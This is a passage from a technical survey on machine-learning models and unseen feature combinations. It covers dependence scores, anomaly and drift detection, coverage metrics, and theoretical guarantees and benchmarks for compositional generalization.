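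Here $c_{12}$ and $c_{23}$ describe the dependence between neighbours in the line, and $c_{13|2}$ describes the dependence remaining between variables 1 and 3 after accounting for variable 2. Taking logarithms splits a record's dependence term into one contribution per pair-copula, so an operator can see which relationship made it strange.

Each pair-copula is chosen from a set of standard families. A poor early choice affects the inputs to later pair-copulas, so the program keeps several candidate models as it goes and refits each remaining one as a whole. It then calibrates its classifications on separate sets of normal and anomalous records. For each class, the resulting set of possible labels contains the right one with a chosen probability, provided new records of that class resemble its calibration records. That assumption is often reasonable for normal records, but the guarantee doesn't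 cover an anomaly that combines features in a way no calibration anomaly did.

The model can also miss some three-way interactions, because the function $c_{13|2}$ has the same parameters whatever value variable 2 takes. Suppose variables 1 and 3 rise together when variable 2 is low and move in opposite directions when it is high, which is a continuous analogue of the even-number rule. A single fixed function would average the two patterns and could show almost no dependence.

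### Ratio tests on records

With categorical features, one can simply count. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, wanted to find unusual records in data such as descriptions of shipping containers arriving in the United States. A model of the full probability tended to flag rare values. The shipper's name alone had more than 4,000 possible values, and over a fifth of the records had a name that occurred only once in training. They instead divided the probability of a combination by what its parts would predict:

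$$r(a,b)=\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the record's values on two non-overlapping groups of features. If each group is a single feature, $\log r$ is the dependence term for that pair. The program checks all groups of up to $k$ features, skips pairs of groups that are nearly independent overall, and scores the record by its lowest ratio. With $k=2$ it detects the combination 111, because it compares the first two features, taken together, with the third.

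The program estimates each probability as $(C+1)/(N+2)$, where $C$ is the number of training records with the given values and $N$ is the total number of records, so that the ratio isn't zero whenever a combination is absent. For a waterbird over land after the deletion, $r$ is then about 0.0013. Suppose that two of the landbird images had shown a desert. A waterbird in a desert would also be a new combination, but its ratio would be about 1.5, and the program would not flag it. This is reasonable because two desert images without a waterbird are very little evidence that waterbirds avoid deserts.

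To create a test with known answers, the researchers altered 1,000 of 10,000 container records by replacing some values with random draws from the same feature's overall distribution. This keeps single values plausible while breaking the links between them. The ratio test found the altered records more precisely than a Bayesian network, a standard model of the joint distribution, whether the researchers replaced up to one, three or seven values. A related score, which measured the rarity of values and combinations without dividing by the frequencies of the parts, did best when the anomalies were real records from another month. That score did very badly on network connections described by 41 features, because even normal connections often had some combination that was absent from the training data.

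Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes (2015), in *Beauty and Brains*, developed a similar score for records such as shopping baskets. They imagine a dataset in which about half of the people drink Coke and the other half Pepsi. Someone who drinks both has two very common habits, and methods that look for unfamiliar contents find nothing odd. If one person in 1,000 drinks both, where independence would predict 250, the score is $\log_2 250$, or about 8 bits. In general, for a record $t$ and a collection $S$ of patterns (sets of items that often occur together, or single items), the score is

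$$\max_{X,Y\in S,\;X,Y\subseteq t}\;\log_2\frac{P(X)\,P(Y)}{P(XY)}.$$

To keep the number of pairs manageable, Bertens and colleagues use a small collection of patterns that summarizes the data well. In artificial datasets of 5,000 to 20,000 records, they planted two patterns that each occurred in 20% of records but appeared together in only one. Their score always ranked the record containing both patterns first. Two earlier methods, OC³ and CompreX, which measure how many bits it takes to describe a record, ranked it near the middle on average, about the same as random ranking.

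The gap was smaller on real data. In a census dataset of 48,842 people, the new score gave its four highest values to a woman recorded as a husband and three men recorded as wives. OC³ also ranked three of these four among its 148 most unusual people. In a table of 101 animals, the new score ranked the platypus first, as the only mammal in the table that lays eggs.

These scores rank records within the dataset that supplied the counts, so every combination they score occurs at least once. Without a correction like the one Das and Schneider use, a new input with an unseen pair would get an infinite score, however little evidence there was about that pair. The scores also depend on the choice of patterns. A search for items that occur together more often than expected would find no two-item patterns in the even-number data, because every pair there occurs exactly as often as expected.

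### Coverage from software testing

Software engineers face a related problem, because a program with many settings can fail on a particular combination of them. Testing every full combination is usually impossible, so they try to cover every combination of $t$ settings, for a small $t$. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply this idea to data. Let $D^t$ be the set of all $t$-way value combinations in a dataset $D$, and $U^t$ the set of those that are possible. Combinatorial coverage is $|D^t|/|U^t|$. Set-difference coverage compares a test set $T$ with a training set $S$:

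$$\mathrm{SDCC}^t(T,S)=\frac{|T^t\setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}.$$

For the birds after the deletion, the test set contains four pairs of values, and one of them is absent from training, so the result for $t=2$ is 0.25. The formula doesn't use probabilities, and a pair seen once counts as much as a pair seen a thousand times.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and which of 25 regions it falls into on a map made by a second network. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when all six pairs of an image's feature values appeared in the upright images, and 18% when at least one pair was missing. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

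The result depended on the choice of features. In early trials without the map region, coverage had no relation to error, because rotation hardly affects ink or loops. One of the four features is the correct digit, which wouldn't be available to a detector used to decide whether to trust the classifier. A pair also counts as missing if one of its values is new, so the poorly classified images may include some from regions that no upright digit reached. Isolating new combinations would require setting those images aside first.

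Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the work to six small data tables, such as measurements of wines and rice grains. They separated the test records that a classifier got right from those it got wrong, and measured what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. The two shares differed for almost every table and classifier. Some of this difference would arise even if mistakes were random, because a good classifier makes few mistakes, and a smaller group of records contains fewer combinations. The differences were also larger for more accurate classifiers, which fits this explanation.

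Coverage can also score a single input. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) use it to choose which examples people should label next. They count an input's unseen $t$-way combinations for each $t$ from 1 to 6 and weight each one by $1/t$. The limit of six comes from software testing, where most failures involve interactions of six or fewer components.

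Larger combinations still account for most of this score. In a record with eight features, one unseen pair makes every larger combination containing it unseen too. This brings the score to at least 12.75, of which the pair itself contributes 0.5. One new value brings it to at least 30.75. A high score can therefore come from a new value, a new pair, or many larger combinations that have not come up yet.

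### Combinations that are absent by chance

Twenty features with ten values each have 19,000 possible pairs of values, 1,140,000 triples and 48,450,000 combinations of four. Suppose the features are independent and all values are equally common, so that all combinations of the same size are equally likely. In 1,000 training records, each triple should occur once on average, and about 37% of triples will not occur at all. A new record from the same source contains 1,140 triples, of which about 420 will be unseen. With 10,000 training records, almost every triple will occur, but about 1,780 of the new record's 4,845 combinations of four will still be unseen. Most absent combinations are therefore absent by chance, and a detector that flagged any record with an unseen combination would flag every record.

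A combination's absence is informative only if we would have expected the combination to occur. If its expected count under independence is $E$, the chance of never seeing it is about $e^{-E}$. For the waterbirds over land, $E$ is around 780, so chance can't explain the absence. When there are many combinations to check, some will be missing by chance unless $E$ is fairly large for all of them. To keep the risk of even one such absence below 5%, $E$ has to be about 13 for the 19,000 pairs (about 1,300 training records), 17 for the triples (about 17,000) and 21 for the combinations of four (about 210,000). Real features have rare values, which need far more data. Two values that each occur in 1% of records reach an expected count of 13 only after 130,000 records.

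Smoothing, such as Das and Schneider's correction, deals with this by treating a combination as normal until there is enough evidence against it. As a result, the detector will miss an impossible combination of two rare values. That matters less if the protected model seldom receives those values, but an operator may specifically want to know about a rare pairing, such as two medicines that few patients take.

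Limiting group size reduces false alarms and computing time. On container records with ten features, Das and Schneider's method took 17 seconds to score 10,000 records when it compared single features, 133 seconds with groups of up to two, and 790 seconds with groups of up to three. On the network connections with 41 features, going from single features to groups of two raised the time from 15 seconds to about two hours. But any limit can miss combinations that are unusual only in larger groups, as the even-number rule shows. The limit of six borrowed from software testing is based on evidence about faults in programs, and there is no obvious reason why features in photographs or medical records should interact in groups of the same size.

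### Comparing whole datasets

Some measures compare a training set with a test set instead of scoring one input. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli et al., 2019) used such a measure to build CFQ, a collection of 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, that a model has to translate into database queries. A program generated each question by applying rules and recorded which rules it used. The paper calls the rules "atoms" and combinations of rules "compounds". "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" together contain all the atoms of "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", but not all of its compounds.

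Let $p_k$ be the share of atom or compound $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in testing. The divergence between the two sets is

$$D_\alpha=1-\sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}\,q_k^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

Keysers and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ for atoms, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds they use $\alpha=0.1$, so that whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. In the bird example, if the test data have the same marginals as the training set but bird and background are independent, the atom divergence is zero. With $\alpha=0.1$, the compound divergence is 0.05 for the original training set and 0.17 after the 56 images are deleted. The correlation-shift measure of Ye and colleagues barely changed in the same comparison.

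To build a hard test, the program adds questions one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to raise the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. The hardest splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained three networks on about 96,000 questions, and all three did well on random splits but badly on the hardest splits.

| Network | Random split | Highest compound divergence |
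|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

This comes close to the clean test of whether models respond to new pairings when the frequency of each part stays fixed. The test questions in the hard splits were also longer on average than the training questions, but across many splits, differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also falls with compound divergence in networks designed for compositional generalization. *CompoST* (2025) finds a similar decline in large language models that translate questions into queries. In the best of its standard experiments, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.45 on the easy dataset to 0.09 on the hard one, where questions deviate more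 from the training data.

Compound divergence predicts how well a model will do on a test set, but not on a single question. It also requires a record of the rules used to generate each example, which CFQ has because a program generated its questions.

People who run models in production also compare datasets, usually to check whether recent inputs still resemble the training data. Many monitors test each feature separately, so they miss changes that affect only the dependence between features. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) acknowledges that its method has a similar limitation. The method requires at least one feature to fail a test, so it misses drift caused by a combination when no single feature stands out. The paper describes this as a rather special case and suggests merging correlated features into one. For the birds, this would mean monitoring the four-valued feature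 "scene". Merging makes the change detectable, but someone has to guess in advance which features to merge, and the number of values to count grows with each feature added.

Other monitors test for changes in dependence directly. *DOMIC* (2026) includes a test case in which one variable begins to determine how widely another varies, while the correlation between them stays at zero. Its control case changes only the variance of one variable, which a dependence monitor should not flag.

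In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared several tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, into which they had introduced artificial changes. The best test computes many nonlinear functions of each whole record, averages them over the old and the new data, and compares the averages, so it can respond to a change in the joint distribution. For strong changes, it raised an alarm in 80.4% of the affected stretches of data and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. A test that examined each feature separately raised an alarm everywhere. It did so because some columns worked like serial numbers and differed even where nothing had changed, since the researchers drew the old and new samples in different ways, and not because the test ignored dependence between features. The experiment also did not isolate changes in dependence, because altering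 the label column could also change how common each label was.

When Pullu and colleagues altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of the rows, even the best test could not reliably distinguish changed from unchanged data. A monitor of this kind could therefore miss a new combination that appears in one input out of 200, although scoring inputs individually might flag each case as it arrives.

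## When a correct answer on a new combination can be guaranteed

A dependence term of minus infinity shows that a combination never occurs in training, but a model may still get that combination right. Suppose a small flat costs €600 a month in the suburbs and €1,000 in the centre, and a large flat in the suburbs costs €900. We have no price for a large flat in the centre. If rent is one amount for size plus another for district, the missing price is 1,000 + 900 − 600 = €1,300. If a large flat costs 1.5 times as much as a small one in every district, the missing price is €1,500. Both rules fit the three known prices, so the data determine the fourth only if we assume something about how the features combine.

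### Additive functions

An additive function, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, adds one amount per feature, and each $f_i$ can be any function of its own feature or group of features. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved that additive models can extrapolate to distributions with new combinations. Their proof mainly covers cases where the marginal distributions change little, although the joint distribution may change much more. It also requires the covariance of the features to be well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature can be predicted almost exactly from the others.

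For example, suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ in training, and the outputs of two models differ by $x_1-x_2$. The models' mean squared disagreement is $2(1-\rho)$ in training and rises to 2 if the features become independent. With $\rho=0.9$, that is a tenfold increase. With $\rho=1$, the models agree perfectly in training but disagree once the features are independent, so no amount of training data can show which one is right. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized".

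### Additive energies

Rents may add up, but images usually don't. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of objects that vary in shape, size and colour, whose effects on any one pixel are unlikely to be a simple sum. They assume instead that the features add up on the scale of log-probabilities:

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{\mathbb Z(z)}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)\Bigr).$$

Each energy $E_i(x,z_i)$ is low when image $x$ fits the value $z_i$, and $\mathbb Z(z)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An image is likely only if it fits all the values, so the formula works like a logical "and". Each energy can be almost any function of the whole image, but it can depend on the value of only one feature.

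For the birds, this assumption makes the missing group a combination of the three others:

$$\log p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})=\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})-\log p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})+\log p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})+\text{const}.$$

The landbird energy is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The water energy cancels in the same way, which leaves the energy for "waterbird" plus the energy for "land".

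Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Two features each take the value −1 or +1, and the points for a combination $(z_1,z_2)$ form a Gaussian cloud centred at that position. The training data leave out (−1, −1). Applying the same sum to the three known clouds gives a cloud with the correct centre, (−1, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (−1, −1). A classifier trained in the usual way to name the combination learns regions only for the three it saw, so it gets at least one feature wrong on every point from the missing combination.

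### The discrete affine hull

To find out which combinations such sums can reach, Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, $\sigma(z)$, with one position for every value of every feature. In the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, a waterbird over land is $(1,0,0,1)$. The discrete affine hull of the training combinations contains every combination $z'$ for which there are weights $\alpha_z$, positive or negative, with

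$$\sigma(z')=\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z^{\text{train}}}\alpha_z\,\sigma(z),\qquad \sum_z\alpha_z=1.$$

For the missing birds, the weights are +1, −1 and +1:

$$(0,1,0,1)-(0,1,1,0)+(1,0,1,0)=(1,0,0,1).$$

Now suppose that training contains only the two matched groups, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. With weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, their weighted sum is $(\alpha,\,1-\alpha,\,\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$. A waterbird over land would need $\alpha=1$ in the first position and $\alpha=0$ in the third, so no choice of weights can produce it.

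By the theorem, if a learned model and a true distribution both have the additive form and agree on every training combination, they also agree on every combination in the hull. Taking logarithms shows that, on each training combination $z$, the learned and true total energies can differ only by a constant $C(z)$ that doesn't depend on the image. The total energy of a combination $z'$ in the hull is the sum of the training energies with weights $\alpha_z$, so there the two differ by $\sum_z\alpha_z C(z)$, which doesn't depend on the image either. Since probabilities have to add up to one, normalising removes this difference, and the distributions are the same.

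Under these assumptions, a correct answer can be guaranteed only inside the hull. If the training data contain only the two matched groups, we can add any function $a(x)$ to the energies for "waterbird" and "land" and subtract it from those for "water" and "landbird". The changes cancel for waterbirds over water and for landbirds over land, so the model still fits the training data perfectly. But the energy of a waterbird over land changes by $2a(x)$, which can be anything. Mahajan and colleagues use a construction of this kind for two features to show that some perfectly fitted models are wrong outside the hull. When bird and background are perfectly correlated, adding more matched photographs therefore doesn't determine the answer for mismatched ones.

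With two features, one can find the hull from a table whose rows are the values of one feature and whose columns are the values of the other. A cell is filled if that pair was observed, and two filled cells are linked if they share a row or a column. A cell is in the hull if and only if a single linked cluster has filled cells in both its row and its column. Dong and Ma's similar condition for discrete additive functions requires the graph of observed pairs to be connected.

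| Combinations in training | New combination | Do they determine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land, landbird over water, waterbird over water | Waterbird over land | Yes |
| Landbird over land, waterbird over water | Waterbird over land | No |
| Red squares, yellow ellipses, blue hearts | Yellow square | No |
| The same, plus red ellipses | Yellow square | Yes |
| The same, plus red ellipses | Blue square | No |
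| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 111 | Yes |

If yellow hearts also occur in training, the shapes and colours form one cluster, and five combinations determine all nine. So a few counterexamples can matter more than their number suggests, if there are enough of each kind to learn from.

The last row of the table is the even-number rule, in which 111 never occurs although every pair of its values does. The table method covers only two features, but the definition of the hull still applies, and 111 is in the hull because it equals half the sum of 011, 101 and 110, minus half of 000. So the answer on a combination can be determined even when the combination is as unusual as the dependence term allows.

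With $m$ features of $d$ values each, $m(d-1)+1$ well-chosen combinations are enough to determine all $d^m$. For the 40 yes-or-no attributes of CelebA, that is 41 combinations out of more than a trillion. Mahajan and colleagues prove that a random sample of $2c(md+d\log d)$ combinations suffices with probability above $1-1/c$, for large enough $d$. Five features with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and about 3,000 random ones would be enough with 95% probability. In real data, though, the missing combinations are seldom random, because correlations between features remove the mismatched combinations that link the clusters.

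### Turning the theorem into a classifier

Modelling the full distribution of images is difficult because the normalising constant is an integral over all possible images. CRM, the training method of Mahajan and colleagues, avoids this by training a classifier that predicts the whole combination:

$$\hat p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \hat E_i(x,z_i)+\log \hat p(z)-\hat B(z)\Bigr).$$

Here $\hat p(z)$ is the share of training images with combination $z$, and the bias $\hat B(z)$ replaces the logarithm of the normalising constant. After training, the method uses equal shares for all combinations, including the missing ones, instead of the training shares. Training provides no bias for a missing combination, so the method also computes new biases by averaging over the training images, with more weight on images to which the model assigns low probability. To get the kind of bird, it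 then adds up the probabilities over the backgrounds.

If the first step recovers the training probabilities exactly for every possible image, and the assumed test shares are right, the result is the best possible classifier for the test distribution. It can still mislabel an ambiguous photograph, because only its probabilities are guaranteed to be correct.

"Every possible image" is a demanding condition because the theory assumes that each image has some probability, however small, under each training combination. In the plane, the known clouds overlap the missing one, so some training points fall near (−1, −1). If the clouds were 20 standard deviations apart, almost no training points would fall there, and the classifier's behaviour in that region would depend on how the network extrapolates. A finite set of landbird photographs may likewise contain nothing resembling a gull in a forest.

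Mahajan and colleagues also left out one group at a time from three datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. MetaShift has images of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors. MultiNLI has pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither, with negation words as the misleading feature. CivilComments has toxic and non-toxic online comments that mention one of eight demographic groups. The training data for a sixth dataset, NICO++, already lacked 23 of its 360 combinations of object and setting. Logit correction is an earlier method that adjusts the classifier's outputs for how often the label and the misleading feature occur together. The figures are accuracies on the worst combination, averaged over the choice of missing group.

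| Dataset | Plain | GroupDRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, none missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 40.3% | n/a |

On Waterbirds, logit correction came within about three points of CRM, but on CelebA it was 24 points behind. On a version of CelebA with five features instead of two, CRM's lead over the next-best method grew from 14 to 28.9 points. Computing new biases is the step that comes from the theory. When the researchers skipped it and kept the biases from training, CRM lost between 9 and 28 points on every dataset.

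The averages include some poor results. When one particular group was missing from MultiNLI, CRM's accuracy fell to 31.0%, even though the other five groups determine the missing one if the assumptions hold. CRM's lead on NICO++ is also smaller than the 4.3-point standard error of its score.

### What ordinary training does with the missing cell

Most classifiers don't have an additive form built in. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) used kernel models to study what standard training does without one. A kernel model's output for an input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. These models closely approximate some neural networks, such as very wide ones whose internal representations hardly change during training.

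The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many feature values they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Under this assumption, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output is a sum of terms, one for each part of the input that occurred in training, where a part is a single value or a set of values. For two features, the output on a training combination is

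$$f(x)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2).$$

The term $f_{12}$ lets the model fit any training data. On a new combination that term is absent, so the output is $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$. With three features, the output on a new combination also includes a term for each pair of its values that occurred together in training.

So the model can memorize anything but can only generalize by adding. This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose A and C belong to one family and D and F to another, and the model has to tell whether two items belong together after seeing other pairs from which this follows. If the four pairs below are all new, a sum of single-item terms must satisfy

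$$f(A,C)+f(D,F)=f(A,F)+f(D,C).$$

The correct answers are "yes" for both pairs on the left and "no" for both on the right, so at least one output must be wrong. Ranking items is possible, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of one term per item.

Even when an additive solution exists, training may not find it. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one failure memorization leak. Among all the weights that fit the training data, these models learn the ones with the smallest total square, which usually spreads the work over every available term. Some of the answer then ends up in $f_{12}$ and is missing on new combinations. In one task, the model adds two numbers between −4 and 4 after seeing only pairs that contain a zero. Its answer on new pairs is the true sum multiplied by

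$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is how many numbers the training set pairs with everything (here just one, the zero) and $S$ is the share of the representation devoted to each single number. If $S$ is 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the pair, $m$ is 0.67 and the model gives about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With four such numbers, $m$ rises to 0.89. Only a representation with no share for the pair gets the sum right.

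The other failure is shortcut bias. A context signal indicates which of two features determines the category. In the hardest version of the task, training leaves out every case where feature 1 points to category 2 and feature 2 points to category 1. In the remaining data, predicting the category from the context alone is right two thirds of the time, but in the missing cases it is always wrong. Kernel models got either all the missing cases right or none, depending on how strongly their representation encoded pairs of values compared with single values.

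If a model could use only terms that pair the context with each feature, the training cells would determine its answers for the missing cells, because the training cells within each context form one linked cluster. The models that fail do so because they can also memorize whole combinations. They rely on the shortcut and memorize the training cases it gets wrong.

A similar calculation for the birds shows how a model can follow a shortcut even though three groups determine the fourth. Suppose a kernel model is fitted exactly to one typical image from each of the three known groups, with landbirds labelled −1 and waterbirds +1. Identical combinations have a similarity of 1. If sharing either the bird or the background gives a similarity of 0.4, the output for a waterbird over land is +0.47, which has the correct sign but is less than half the target of +1. If sharing the bird gives only 0.1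 and sharing the background gives 0.7, the output is −0.15, and the model misclassifies the waterbird as a landbird. The second case violates the equal-similarity assumption of Lippl and Stachenfeld, but it is plausible for photographs in which the background fills most of the frame.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in networks trained on pairs of images, including convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. Sums of this kind predicted the networks' outputs well. The outputs were too close to zero in the addition task. This effect was weaker in a convolutional network when the two digits were farther apart in the picture, which makes the network encode them more separately. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest context task. The theory does not bound the size of these effects in deep networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large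 language models.

### Interactions from one feature at a time

Drug researchers often have data on each drug alone and want to predict what two drugs do together. An additive model can fill in the missing combinations, but by assumption the drugs then don't interact. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that such data can sometimes determine the interaction as well. Their model of the response is

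$$Y=\sum_j f_j(X_j)+\sum_k g_k\bigl(\beta_k^{\top}X+h_k(\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise enters inside the nonlinear functions $g_k$, and the method depends on this.

Suppose the response to two drugs is $Y=\exp(x_1+x_2+\varepsilon)$, where each dose is 0 or 1. Either drug alone raises the median response from 1 to about 2.7, so an additive model predicts 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4 for the two together. The true median is $e^2$, or 7.4. The spread of the single-drug data provides evidence of this interaction, because adding a dose has the same effect as increasing the noise by 1. Random variation therefore puts some single-drug responses in the range where the two-drug responses lie. If the noise were instead added at the end, as in $Y=\exp(x_1+x_2)+\varepsilon$, the single-drug data would look the same with and without the interaction.

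By the theorem, two models of this form with the same single-feature distributions also agree on every combination within the observed ranges. Its assumptions are strong. The interaction part must increase steadily with the noise, the noise must be unbounded inside each $g_k$, and each $g_k$ must be built from exponentials and polynomials without being a plain polynomial. If there are several interactions, they must involve different sets of features, and the noise must grow at different rates in them. The neural network that implements the method, DExtrI, doesn't enforce all of these conditions.

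Šola and colleagues trained the model on two collections of single-drug experiments on cancer cells and tested it on drug combinations. They measured error as the mean squared error, with responses scaled by their standard deviation in the training data.

| Drug data | DExtrI | Additive network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

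On O'Neil, DExtrI was clearly the best of the methods tested, but its typical error was still about as large as the standard deviation of the training responses. On ALMANAC, the additive network did better, which suggests that DExtrI's extra structure can increase error where interactions are weak or take another form. Eight tasks involved predicting how well a network's settings work together from 39 trials that varied one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of them, though its lead on one of the seven was negligible.

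### A necessary and sufficient condition

Each of these guarantees assumes a particular formula. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a more general condition, with a proof checked in the theorem prover Lean. Li treats a task as a series of steps, each of which takes some inputs and produces an output. A model provably generalizes to new combinations if and only if its steps are arranged like those of the task and, on the training data, each intermediate result distinguishes exactly the cases that the task treats as different.

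Li's example has three binary inputs and two steps. The first step checks whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and the second checks whether that result differs from $x_3$. Training includes all eight possible inputs except 100 and 110. A network with the same two steps, trained with noise and a penalty that remove superfluous information from the intermediate result, got both missing inputs right in all 25 runs. An ordinary network got both wrong every time, and so did the two-step network without the noise and penalty.

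Removing 001 and 011 from training also brought accuracy to zero. In the four remaining examples, the answer always equals $x_2$, so the network can pass $x_2$ on as its intermediate result.

The "only if" half depends heavily on Li's assumption that a model can provably generalize only if every input to every step has occurred in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". In the rent example, the step that adds the two amounts receives a new pair, but the answer is still guaranteed because we know that the step is addition. Li counts constraints of this kind, such as using a linear model, as equivalent conditions. The condition is therefore most informative about tasks whose steps take few possible inputs. It also requires someone to know the structure of the task in advance, which Li regards as unavoidable and gives as a reason for not testing on large real-world benchmarks.

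### Real images and text

Waterbirds suits the additive assumption unusually well. Mahajan and colleagues show that the energies add up exactly when different features control different pixels, and Waterbirds nearly meets this condition because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In real photographs, a gull may look different in forest light than it does at sea. A separate energy for the bird can't represent this effect, because it also depends on the background.

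For text, Mahajan and colleagues suggest one energy for whether a comment is toxic and another for which group it mentions. This seems reasonable for general abuse, but some words are insulting only when aimed at a particular group, and they would need an energy that depends on both features. Negation in MultiNLI raises a similar problem, since its effect depends on what is being negated. This may be why CRM loses 16 points on MultiNLI when a group is missing, although the experiment can't tell us whether the assumption failed or the training was imperfect.

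If the training data contain more combinations than the prediction needs, one can test the additive assumption by hiding a known combination, predicting it from the rest and comparing the two. When two features with $r$ and $c$ values form one linked cluster, $r+c-1$ well-chosen combinations determine the whole table. NICO++ has 337 combinations in training and needs only 65, which leaves 272 for checking. The reduced bird data have three and need all three, which leaves none for testing the assumption. Any weakness in the link between the groups also carries over to the prediction, and here the link is 184 landbirds over water.

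### Flagging every new combination

A detector that flags every new combination would flag a waterbird over land whether training contained the other three groups or only the two matched ones, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. If training contained only the matched groups, the flag is justified even if the model happens to answer correctly, because the training data support the opposite answer equally well. If training contained all three other groups, the flag may be unnecessary for a model trained with CRM, which kept at least 73% accuracy on its worst combination whichever group was missing from Waterbirds. The flag is useful for the plain classifier, which was trained on the same photographs but did worse than guessing on its worst combination.

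A more selective detector could check whether a combination lies in the hull, using only simple linear algebra. It would flag any combination outside the hull. For combinations inside, it would accept the model's answer only if the model has the additive form and that form has passed tests on hidden combinations. Such a detector needs training data with labelled features, which Mahajan and colleagues name as a key limitation of their own method. It also has to recognise the feature values of each new input. If it relies on the plain classifier for this, it will mistake many waterbirds over land for landbirds over land and treat the combination as familiar.

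## How trained models behave on new combinations

The guarantees in the previous section cover models with an additive form, but most models in use don't have one. Researchers study how these other models behave by keeping some combinations out of the training data and then testing on them.

An early example is Lake and Baroni's SCAN benchmark (2018), in which a network has to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data includes "jump" only as a command by itself, but includes other verbs in longer commands too. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice". *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) raised accuracy on this test from 14.0% to 98.8% with a network that builds two separate representations of each command. Accuracy had already been 92.0% on a similar test with "turn left", which is easier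 because turning left is also part of the answer to other training commands, such as "walk left".

### Images with labelled features

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image collections in which every feature has a label. In one collection, each image shows an object of some size, shape and colour in a room with coloured walls. A model has to name the values of three to six features, and its answer counts only if all are right.

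The number $c$ measures the difficulty of a test. Every test image shares at least $c$ feature values with its closest training image. Suppose the features are size, shape and colour, and the test image shows a small blue cube. With $c=2$, the training data includes small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects, but no small blue cubes. With $c=1$, pairs of values are missing too, so there may be no small cubes of any colour. With $c=0$, the test image may have a value that never occurs in training.

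Accuracy mostly rose with $c$, even though the researchers kept the amount and variety of training data fixed. On two of the collections, most models scored close to 100% as long as every pair of values had occurred in training, and struggled once pairs were missing. A network that has learned "small cube" as a single property can still handle its first small blue cube, but it can't learn that property without seeing small cubes. On other collections, the models struggled even when all the pairs were familiar.

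Every model failed on new values ($c=0$) on every collection, partly because a classifier isn't trained to predict labels that never occur in its training data. The failure is therefore only limited evidence that new combinations are the milder problem.

The usual remedies did not help. Models pretrained on a large photograph collection generally did worse than models trained from scratch, and training for up to 240 times as many steps gave similar results. Changing the architecture helped. The table compares an ordinary network, ResNet-18, with two variants on the four collections with complete figures. One variant has a separate network for each feature. The other gives each feature its own first and output layers but shares the layers in between.

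| Image collection | Ordinary network | Own first layer per feature | Own network per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

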